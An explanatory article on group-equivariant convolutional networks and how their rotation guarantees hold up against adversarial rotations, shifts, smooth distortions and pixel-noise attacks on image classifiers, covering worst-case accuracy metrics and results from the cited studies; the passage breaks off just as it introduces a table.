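# How group-equivariant convolutional networks perform under worst-case rotations, distortions and pixel noise

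## What does a group-equivariant network promise?

A group-equivariant convolutional network (G-CNN) is an image classifier whose layers have a built-in symmetry, for instance under quarter turns. When the input image turns, the features inside the network turn with it because of the network's design rather than its training. Cohen and Welling (2016) introduced these networks in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* as a way to get more accuracy from fewer images. Other researchers later asked whether the same design protects a classifier against an adversary who picks, for each image, a rotation, shift, distortion or pixel change that makes the classifier fail. Because an adversary can choose changes that the design's guarantee does not cover, the exact terms of that guarantee matter.

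### Convolution and shifts

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixel values and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier for MNIST, the dataset of small handwritten digits on which much of this research began, returns ten scores.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns pixels into scores mostly through convolutions. A convolution uses a filter, a small grid of weights, often 3×3. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter, which is why *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (Kundu and Kondor, 2025) explains the operation as pattern matching. The layer repeats this calculation at every position to produce a grid of numbers called a feature map. The network then applies a simple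 nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer takes the feature maps as its input image.

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the feature map by the same amount. If a digit moves three pixels to the right, the filter's responses to it also move three pixels to the right. This property still holds when many such layers are stacked, except at the edges. *HexaConv* (2018) points out that it holds exactly only on an infinite plane with zeros beyond the picture's border.

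Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image and then convolving it with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. Unless the network also contains that rotated filter, it extracts different information from the two images. Ordinary CNNs cope by learning many rotated versions of the same filter, which uses up weights and training examples. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2017) call this "learning by rote" in *Oriented Response Networks*.

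### Groups, equivariance and invariance

A group is a set of transformations in which chaining any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C4. For example, two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, and a 270-degree rotation undoes a 90-degree one. CN is the group of rotations in steps of 360/N degrees, so C8 has steps of 45 degrees and C16 has steps of 22.5. Combining C4 with shifts by whole pixels gives the group p4, and adding mirror reflections gives p4m.

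A member g of the group acts on an image x by moving its pixels. The new image gx has, at position p, the value that x had at g⁻¹p, the position that g carries to p. A function f, which may be one layer or a whole network, is *equivariant* to the group if

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every image x and every g in the group. Here ρ(g) is a fixed, known operation on the features. It need not look like a rotation. It only has to chain the way the transformations do, so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). *Invariance* is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing:

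f(gx) = f(x).

A classifier of randomly rotated digits should have an invariant output, and the usual way to get one is to make every layer equivariant and add an invariant step at the end. Cohen and Welling argue that if every feature discards its orientation, later layers have no information about whether the parts of an object are in the right relation to each other. They tested this on rotated MNIST, a version of the dataset with 10,000 training digits, each at a random angle. An ordinary CNN had an error of 5.03%, a p4 network that discarded orientation after every layer had 3.21%, and a p4 network that kept orientation until the end had 2.28%.

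### The 2016 construction

The first layer of a G-CNN is a *lifting* layer. An ordinary convolution compares the image with shifted copies of a filter ψ. The lifting layer compares it with copies that every member of the group has transformed:

[x ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y x(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where the sum runs over pixel positions y (and over colour channels, left out here). For p4, g stands for a position together with one of four orientations. In code, the layer makes four turned copies of each filter and runs four ordinary convolutions. On a square grid the turning costs nothing in precision, because a quarter turn merely moves a 3×3 filter's nine weights to new places. The output is four feature maps per filter, one for each orientation.

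From the second layer on, the input has an orientation axis as well as two spatial ones, and the filters need one too. This is the *group convolution*:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

with h running over all positions and all orientations. A 3×3 filter now has four slices of nine weights. To turn it by 90 degrees, the layer rotates each slice and also moves the slices one place round the cycle. Such a filter can pick out a combination like "a horizontal stroke just above a vertical one" and then find the same combination in a picture that has turned as a whole.

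The proof of equivariance takes one substitution. Transforming the input by some u in the group turns f(h) into f(u⁻¹h). Replacing h with uh then turns f(u⁻¹h) back into f(h) and changes the filter from ψ(g⁻¹h) to ψ(g⁻¹uh), which equals ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h). The result is the original output evaluated at u⁻¹g instead of g, which is the original output transformed by u. The proof doesn't depend on the weights in ψ, so equivariance holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. Applying a nonlinear function to each number separately preserves equivariance, and so does adding a constant, provided all four orientations get the same one.

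The last step is to pool over rotations by taking the maximum (or the mean) of the four orientation values at each position. This leaves a single map that turns with the picture. Pooling over positions then reduces the map to one number that stays the same when the picture turns. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses a group-pooling layer of this kind at the end of a p4 network. A coding tutorial from Posit builds a small C4 network that averages over positions and rotations before its final linear layer.

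### One filter in four orientations

Take a filter with ones in its top row and zeros elsewhere. Successive quarter turns anticlockwise put the ones in the left column, the bottom row and the right column. Take also a tiny image with rows 1 1 1, 0 0 1 and 0 0 0: a bar along the top with a short hook at the right. After a quarter turn anticlockwise its rows are 1 1 0, 1 0 0 and 1 0 0. Multiplying and adding gives these responses:

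| Where the filter has its ones | Top row | Left column | Bottom row | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Image after a quarter turn | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The lower row contains the same four numbers, each shifted one place to the right, with the last moved to the front. This cyclic shift is the ρ(g) of the definition. In a larger image, the numbers would also move to the rotated position. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention for Vision* (Romero and Cordonnier, 2020) describes this pattern as a rotation plus a cyclic permutation. Both rows have a maximum of 3 and a mean of 1.5, so max pooling and mean pooling both give an invariant result. An ordinary CNN with only the top-row filter would output 3 before the rotation and 2 after it.

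Without the pooling, the four numbers would go straight to a dense layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Many ordinary classifiers end in such a layer. If the sum is the first number minus the second, with a positive result meaning class A and a negative one class B, the original image scores 3 − 1 = 2 and is assigned to class A. The turned image scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is assigned to class B, even though the features are perfectly equivariant.

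**An equivariant network that ends in ordinary dense layers is not an invariant classifier.** The dense layer in this example would be invariant only if its four weights were equal, and ordinary training does not make them equal. Similarly, when a dense layer reads a whole feature map position by position, its output depends on where features appear. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, therefore add an invariant map and spatial pooling before the dense classifier in every model in their MNIST comparison, and these two steps guarantee invariant predictions.

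### Steerable filters and continuous angles

A network can cover more angles by storing more rotated copies of each filter, but the computation grows with the number of copies. Steerable filters avoid this. A filter is steerable if every rotated version of it is a weighted sum of a few fixed filters. The simplest case is a filter whose weights vary as cos φ, where φ is the angle around its centre. Rotating it by θ gives cos(φ − θ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ, so the network can produce the filter at any angle from two stored filters, cos φ and sin φ.

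Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, built a CNN entirely from filters of this type, the circular harmonics. Each has the form R(r) e^(i(mφ+β)), where r is the distance from the filter's centre. Training sets the radial profile R and the phase β. The whole number m, the rotation order, sets how many waves the weights make around a ring. Rotating the patch under the filter by θ multiplies the complex-valued response by e^(imθ), which leaves its size unchanged and advances its phase by mθ. When m = 0, the response is invariant. Orders add up from layer to layer, so the network keeps responses of different order in separate streams, and its nonlinear functions change only the size of a response, not its phase. A stream that reaches the output with total order zero is invariant to rotation by any angle, not just multiples of 90 degrees.

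That guarantee is much broader than p4's, and it rests on a stronger assumption. The proof rotates each patch about the filter's centre and treats the image as a continuous function, although real images are grids of samples.

Weiler and Cesa put both designs into one theory. They write down the condition a filter k must satisfy for its layer to be equivariant,

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹ (where x is now a position in the filter),

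and solve it for all groups of rotations and reflections of the plane. G-CNNs and Harmonic Networks both come out as special cases. The theory also permits a network to give up symmetry on purpose. Edges in a photograph occur at all angles but horses are mostly upright, so the early layers can be equivariant to rotations and the later ones only to reflections. A network with that restriction does not promise invariance to rotating the whole picture, even though most of its layers are equivariant to rotation.

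### Rotating filters with alignment

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked G-CNNs, Harmonic Networks and the Oriented Response Networks of Zhou and colleagues. Oriented Response Networks store one filter with an orientation axis and rotate it to 4 or 8 orientations during the convolution. Steps of 45 degrees do not fit a square grid, so the rotation involves interpolation or an approximate reshuffling of the weights. Li, Wang and Lee (2021), in *FILTRA*, showed that such filters satisfy the same steerability condition and that the features move one place round the cycle of orientations when the image turns by one step.

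The features are thus equivariant, and Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to make them invariant. ORPooling takes the maximum over orientations. ORAlign finds the orientation with the strongest response and moves it to the front of the cycle. In the example above, ORAlign turns both 3, 1, 0, 2 and 2, 3, 1, 0 into 3, 1, 0, 2. ORAlign removes the rotation but keeps the arrangement of the other responses, which ORPooling discards.

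### Estimating a rotation and undoing it

Another approach keeps the filters unchanged and straightens the image. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a small "localisation" network that predicts a transformation from the image, for example the six numbers of an affine map (a combination of rotation, scaling, skew and shift). A grid generator computes where in the input each output pixel should come from, and a sampler interpolates the values to produce the corrected image, which is passed to the classifier. Training the whole system requires only class labels, not the true angle of each image.

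A Spatial Transformer's localisation network is an ordinary network, so nothing guarantees that turning its input by 30 degrees will change its estimate by 30 degrees. When Zhou and colleagues trained on upright digits and tested on rotated ones, a plain CNN had an error of 56.28%. Adding a rotation-only Spatial Transformer to the same CNN reduced the error only to 55.59%.

Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019), in *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, call the missing property self-consistency, which means that if the image turns by an extra θ, the estimated angle must increase by exactly θ. Rotating the image back by the estimated angle then gives the same picture every time, because the extra θ cancels. The network can treat any orientation as upright, as long as it always uses the same one. To get self-consistency by construction, they resample the image in polar coordinates, where a rotation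 about the centre becomes a shift along the angle axis, and convolutions are already equivariant to shifts. In their test on rotated MNIST, a rotation-equivariant estimator was self-consistent, apart from small interpolation errors, after 10,000 training examples, while an ordinary CNN estimator was self-consistent only over a limited range of angles after 50,000.

Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues (2017), in *Polar Transformer Networks*, use a similar change of coordinates but predict the centre first. A log-polar map around that centre turns rotation into a vertical shift and scaling into a horizontal one, and a conventional CNN processes the result. The guarantee holds only if the predicted centre stays at the same point on the object when the picture turns, because otherwise the rotation does not become a pure shift. The centre predictor is itself an ordinary convolutional network.

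Canonicalisation is the general name for turning each input to a standard pose before classifying it. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) does this for a finite group by passing every transformed copy of the image through one network and choosing the pose by comparing each output with a reference vector. Transforming the input by a member of the group only reorders the copies, so the same copy is chosen, barring ties, and can be passed to any existing classifier.

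### The terms of the guarantee

A p4 network that pools over orientations and positions before its classifier is guaranteed to give identical scores to all four quarter turns of an image, whatever the image and the weights. This requires a square image, so that a quarter turn moves pixels without blending them. It also requires any layer that subsamples its feature map to keep a grid that a quarter turn maps onto itself. Under these conditions, an adversary limited to quarter turns cannot change the network's answer.

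The guarantee is weaker for shifts. It holds only if no content runs off the edge, and subsampling matters here too. Cohen and Welling note that keeping every second position leaves a p4 layer equivariant only to shifts by multiples of two pixels. With two such layers in a row, the shifts must be multiples of four pixels.

A p4 network has no guarantee for turns of 30 or 45 degrees, though it may still do well. Posit's tutorial trained a C4 network on upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits turned by random angles between 0 and 360 degrees. Accuracy was 85.5%, against 44.8% for a comparable ordinary CNN, so the benefit extends beyond quarter turns. But it was still below the 96.7% the C4 network had reached on its training digits. Harmonic Networks and steerable networks for continuous rotation do have a theoretical guarantee at intermediate angles, but it applies to the continuous plane.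 Weiler and Cesa state that on a pixel grid, only quarter turns and the matching reflections are exact symmetries.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer is right. An invariant network that misclassifies an image gives the same wrong answer in every orientation, and one that is invariant to half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 that looks like the same 6 upside down. The group does not include smooth distortions or changes to pixel values, so the guarantee does not cover them. If added noise causes an invariant network to misclassify an upright image, rotating the image and noise together produces the same error.

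### Rotation augmentation and adversarial training

A network can also learn a symmetry through training instead of having it built in. *Rotation augmentation* adds randomly rotated copies of images to the training data, with their labels unchanged. It works with any architecture and covers any angle, but it does not guarantee that f(gx) = f(x) for every image and rotation. Tai and colleagues note that it enforces no invariance on data outside the training set, and Worrall and colleagues call it "not exact". On rotated MNIST, Worrall and colleagues found that augmentation cut an ordinary CNN's error from 5.03% to 3.50%, while their Harmonic Network reached 1.69% without augmentation. The comparison is imperfect because the Harmonic Network had about 50% more parameters.

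*Adversarial training* replaces the random copy with the worst one. For each training image, an attack searches the allowed rotations, shifts or pixel changes for the version the network does worst on, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that version. The search makes training slower. How well the network is protected depends on how good the search was and on whether the protection carries over to new images.

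Either method can be combined with an equivariant architecture. If a network is exactly invariant, training it on copies rotated by elements of its own group adds nothing, because it already gives those copies the same scores as the original. Copies at other angles are still useful, and Cohen and Welling report that G-CNNs benefit from augmentation that uses a larger group than the one built into the network. A gain from augmentation is therefore easily mistaken for a gain from the architecture. To avoid this, Weiler and Cesa trained all 57 models in their MNIST comparison, including the ordinary CNN, with augmentation by the rotations and reflections present in the dataset.

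## How is worst-case robustness measured?

The rotated MNIST error rates above are averages over random angles. An adversary chooses angles deliberately, so worst-case robustness needs a different measure.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Take n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels and a set T of transformations, for example the 36 rotations by 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 350 degrees. Let c(i, t) be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly after transformation t, and 0 if it does not. Then

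average-case accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i (1/|T|) Σ_t c(i, t)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i min_t c(i, t).

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right under every transformation in T, so a single failure makes the image count as wrong.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a classifier fails on each image at exactly one of the 36 angles. Its average-case accuracy is 35/36, or 97.2%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. A second classifier that gets 35 of every 36 images right at all angles, and the remaining image wrong at all angles, has the same average-case accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy is also 97.2%.

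Worst-case accuracy over a finite set T of transformations cannot exceed average-case accuracy. It also cannot be lower than 1 − |T|(1 − average), because each misclassified transformed copy makes at most one image count as wrong. Worst-case and average-case accuracy are equal when the classifier's prediction for each image is the same under every transformation in T. A p4 network with an invariant output meets this condition if T contains only the four rotations by multiples of 90°.

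In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use the same definition for any set of changes, including infinite sets, and call the result robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on the set, which researchers try to choose so that the correct label stays the same. This is why most rotation attacks stop well short of a full turn. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) point out that large transformations, such as turning a tower upside down, are rare in nature and can make people mislabel the picture too.

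A study that uses attacks may report an average instead of a worst case. Dumont and colleagues give an "attack success rate", the average fraction of attacks that fool the classifier, excluding images it already gets wrong. If the attacks were the 36 rotations and a classifier failed on every image at one of those angles, this rate would be 2.8%, although the classifier's worst-case accuracy would be 0%. Their figures subtracted from 100 are therefore not comparable with worst-case accuracies.

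### Grid search over rotations and shifts

The standard rotation attack comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2019. It has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

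v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Engstrom and colleagues allow up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image size. That means 3 pixels for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it means 24 pixels. The grid search then goes as follows:

1. Take 5 equally spaced horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. On CIFAR-10 the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2 degrees apart. There are 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations.
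2. Produce the transformed image for each combination.
3. Run the classifier on all of them.
4. If it gets any of them wrong, keep that one as the adversarial example and count the image as a failure.

Yang and colleagues use the same grid and call the resulting worst-case accuracy *grid accuracy*.

Step 2 involves two choices that affect the result, the first of which is interpolation. To fill an output pixel, the program computes which point of the original lands there, and that point usually lies between pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the point is 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down, the weights are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the upper two pixels, and 0.42 and 0.18 for the lower two. The averaging blurs the picture a little, so a rotation attack changes pixel values as well as positions. Interpolation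 is also why rotating a digital image twice by 15 degrees produces a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees, an example given in *TSS* (2020), which presents a method for proving robustness to image transformations.

The other choice is padding, which fills the empty areas left at the edges when a picture is rotated or shifted. Engstrom and colleagues fill them with black. Rotating or shifting also pushes some content out of the frame. To check whether this lost content explained the failures, they repeated the test on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view, using networks trained on such images. Grid accuracy was still low, at 6.6% on CIFAR-10 (2.8% without the margin) and 15.4% on ImageNet (31.4% without it), so cropping was not the cause.

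The fill strongly affects measured accuracy, though. One CIFAR-10 network, which Engstrom and colleagues trained on random rotations and shifts with black fill, had a grid accuracy of 59.9% when the attack also used black. When the attack filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge, accuracy was only 40.6%. A network trained with mirrored fill did better against mirrored attacks (54.0%) than against black ones (41.5%). With rotation augmentation, a network apparently learns partly about rotation and partly about what the borders of rotated pictures look like. Yang and colleagues raise a related concern that networks that estimate the rotation and undo it could infer the angle from the black edges. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) also reports better robustness with padding that repeats image content than with stark borders.

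Grid search runs the classifier 775 times per image, or 7.75 million times for a test set of 10,000. This is practical for testing, and the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. But it is feasible only because there are just three parameters to search. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and trying just two values for each would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs. Grid search is also too slow for adversarial training, where it would multiply the training time by nearly the size of the grid. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) likewise uses it to test trained networks but not to train them.

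### Random sampling and gradient ascent

*Worst-of-k* takes less computation than an exhaustive search. It draws k random combinations of angle and shift from the allowed range, runs the classifier on each and keeps the one it does worst on. With k = 1 this is an ordinary random test, and as k grows it approaches an exhaustive search. If a fraction p of all transformations cause the classifier to get an image wrong, k draws find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For k = 10, that probability is 89% when p is 20% but under 10% when p is 1%, so worst-of-10 usually misses errors that only a few transformations cause.

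*Gradient ascent* uses the network's weights to raise the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Bilinear interpolation is differentiable except where a sampled point crosses a pixel position, so the attacker can compute how the loss changes with θ, δu and δv. The attack starts from random values of all three, then repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the loss and brings them back into the allowed range if they leave it. Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range.

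They ran all three searches on ordinary CNNs with no built-in rotation symmetry: a small network for MNIST and residual networks (deep CNNs with shortcut connections between layers) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained the augmented versions on images randomly rotated and shifted within the same range as the attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Original images | One random transformation | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
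|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

Accuracy on random transformations can overstate worst-case robustness. The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 90.9% of randomly transformed images correctly, slightly above its accuracy on the originals, but the grid search found a transformation that caused an error for about four images in ten. The gap between random and grid accuracy was wider on ImageNet, where augmentation raised grid accuracy by less than two percentage points.

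Combining rotations with shifts causes much of the drop in accuracy. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, grid accuracy was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. A test that only rotates images can miss many of the failures.

The table also shows that gradient ascent is a weak attack. In every row, it fooled the network less often than ten random transformations did. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was slightly higher after 200 gradient steps than on a single random transformation. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained against gradient-based rotations and shifts, which scored 89.9% against the gradient attack and 69.7% against the grid. They describe the gradient result as "a very loose upper bound".

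Gradient search can still be useful in training. Yang and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises different outputs for an image and its transformed copy. Networks trained with gradient search then had slightly better grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 than those trained with worst-of-10, although worst-of-10 did better without the term. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, replacing random augmentation with worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet, but made training about six times slower. Neither group changed the architecture to get these gains.

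### Why gradients fail on angles and shifts

Gradient ascent can miss the rotations and shifts that fool a network, because its uphill steps may not lead to a high loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as the angle and horizontal shift varied, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. An attack that starts near a low peak climbs it and stops, even if the network still classifies the image correctly there. The plots for MNIST have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient barely indicates which way to step. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so a classifier may fail at some angles, classify the image correctly at larger ones, and fail again at still larger ones.

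Gradients are enough for attacks that change individual pixels, because it hardly matters which peak in the loss the attack reaches. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted a gradient attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different peaks, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that separate peaks are such an obstacle for rotations because rotations have few parameters. Having few parameters also makes exhaustive search possible.

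### Smooth distortions

Rotations and shifts move the whole image rigidly. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that can move each pixel separately. It has two parameters per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit, which is too many for a grid search.

The attack gives every pixel p of the new image a displacement (Δu_p, Δv_p), which points to the place in the original from which p takes its value. Together the displacements form a flow field f. If p is at (u_p, v_p), its source is at u = u_p + Δu_p and v = v_p + Δv_p, and bilinear sampling fills it in:

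x_adv(p) = Σ_q x(q) (1 − |u − u_q|) (1 − |v − v_q|),

where q runs over the four pixels around the source point. No noise is added, since every new value is a blend of existing neighbouring values. The attack then looks for the flow that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ L_flow(f).

The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong class t that the attacker has chosen. Writing g_i for the score of class i,

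L_adv = max( max_{i≠t} g_i(x_adv) − g_t(x_adv), κ ).

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0. The term is then positive while some other class outscores t, and becomes zero once t is ahead. The second term keeps the distortion smooth by comparing each pixel's displacement with those of its neighbours N(p):

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_{q∈N(p)} √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

Shifting the whole image moves every pixel by the same amount, so every difference is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty is large where neighbouring pixels move in different directions, which would tear or crumple the image. The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their main experiments and minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves.

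The attack succeeded in 99.95% to 100% of attempts against three MNIST networks, and in 99.56% and 98.84% against two residual networks on CIFAR-10. The largest displacements tended to lie along the edges of the digit or object. To check whether the pictures still looked natural, Xiao and colleagues showed people an original ImageNet-style image beside its distorted version for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. People chose the distorted one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

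Adversarial training on pixel changes gave only partial protection against stAdv, which still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time. Against one CIFAR-10 network, stAdv succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a one-step pixel attack.

Unlike the grid search, stAdv sets no fixed limit on how far pixels may move and only penalises uneven movement. A success rate near 100% therefore means that, for nearly every image, the optimiser found some distortion that fools the network. A more robust network might differ only in the size of the distortion needed to fool it. The rate also depends on τ, which Dumont and colleagues set to 0.10 in their tests of equivariant networks, so success rates from studies with different settings are not directly comparable.

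### Changes to pixel values

An L-infinity attack leaves every pixel in place and may change each value by at most ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, Croce and colleagues use ε = 8/255, about 0.031, for CIFAR-10 and 4/255, about 0.016, for ImageNet. Some papers write the CIFAR-10 limit as 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual limit for MNIST is much larger, at 0.3, because the digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable under heavy noise. Mądry and colleagues point out that limits above 0.5 make no sense, since an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

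The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. The reasoning behind it starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If there are n pixel values and the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.05, the score changes by 4.8. If the signs were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.09. The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy is thus at least as important for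 pixel noise as for rotation, and a network can withstand a great deal of random noise and still fail under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. With ε = 0.25, it caused one of their MNIST networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

For a network that is not linear, the gradient changes along the way, and one large step can miss the best direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

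xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ).

If a pixel has changed by more than ε, the projection Π brings it back to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a random point within this limit. Repeating the attack from several different starting points makes it stronger.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, and their results show how much the measured robustness of the same network depends on the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. At ε = 0.3, their MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

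A single attack with badly chosen settings can make a network look more robust than it is, so Croce and colleagues test with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Different types of attack can also be combined. Engstrom and colleagues found that adding PGD to rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses the two caused separately.

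### What an attack proves

Anyone can confirm a failure found by an attack by running the classifier on the altered image, and the only possible dispute is whether the original label still applies. If an attack finds no failure, a stronger one may still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an *upper bound* on worst-case accuracy over the full set of allowed changes.

The bound can be far above the true worst-case accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network was 62.7% accurate against gradient ascent, but its worst-case accuracy is at most 2.8%. A defence can also stop a particular attack without making the network robust. Xiao and colleagues found that blurring stAdv images from CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 average restored the correct label for about half of them. But when they included the blur in the network that the attack optimised against, the attack's success rate returned to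 nearly 100%.

Grid search is much more reliable, but it doesn't test the angles and shifts between grid points. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating some tests on a finer grid, with 10 shifts along each axis and 75 angles, or 7,500 combinations. For three CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.7%, from 70.4% to 68.3% and from 75.9% to 74.6%. They call these reductions minor and keep the coarser grid. That seems reasonable for judging whether a network is broadly robust, but a difference of one or two points between two architectures could come from the choice of grid.

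The choice of angles matters even more for an equivariant network. Testing an invariant p4 network only at quarter turns can't reveal weakness at 45 degrees, so a fair test has to include intermediate angles.

A certificate proves that the classifier is right for every angle in an interval. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) does this by computing bounds that contain every possible version of the transformed image. The share of test images certified is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and it can be very low. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* certified only 1% of test images under 1-degree camera rotations for a runway classifier with no robustness training, but an attack would not necessarily fool the classifier on the other 99%.

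## Why does the promise weaken between the group's angles?

An adversary can choose any rotation angle, and most angles are not in the network's group. Exact C4 invariance still constrains the network's output at those angles, but less than one might expect. Larger groups such as C8 and C16 leave smaller gaps between angles, but invariance to their rotations is no longer exact on a pixel grid.

### The same 90 degrees, four times over

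Let R(θ)x be the image x after a rotation by θ, resampled onto the same square grid. To rotate by θ + 90 degrees, a program can resample the picture at θ and then give the result a quarter turn, which only moves pixels to new places. This produces exactly the same picture as a single rotation by θ + 90, including the blur and the black corners. A network f with exact C4 invariance gives the same scores with or without the final quarter turn, so

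f(R(θ + 90)x) = f(R(90)R(θ)x) = f(R(θ)x).

The scores therefore repeat every 90 degrees. Take any window of 90 degrees, say from a to a + 90. Every angle in the full turn has a partner in that window with identical scores. If c(x, θ) is 1 when the network labels R(θ)x correctly and 0 when it does not, then

min c(x, θ) over 0 ≤ θ < 360 = min c(x, θ) over a ≤ θ < a + 90.

Worst-case accuracy over a full turn equals worst-case accuracy over any 90-degree window. In a test with 36 angles spaced 10 degrees apart, only nine can give different results. This leaves the adversary fewer distinct angles to try, but it doesn't make the network harder to fool at those nine.

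C4 invariance guarantees the same scores only for pictures that differ by a multiple of 90 degrees, so it guarantees nothing about how a classifier's scores at 10 and 40 degrees compare. For example, averaging any classifier's scores over the four quarter turns of its input makes it exactly C4-invariant. But if the original classifier gives the highest score to the same wrong class at 40, 130, 220 and 310 degrees, the averaged classifier also chooses that class at all four angles.

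### How far an angle can be from the group

The rotations in CN are 360/N degrees apart, so every angle is within 180/N degrees of one of them. The attacks researchers use most often cover a limited range, such as the 30 degrees in either direction used by Engstrom and colleagues. The table shows what each group would guarantee within such a range if its equivariance were exact.

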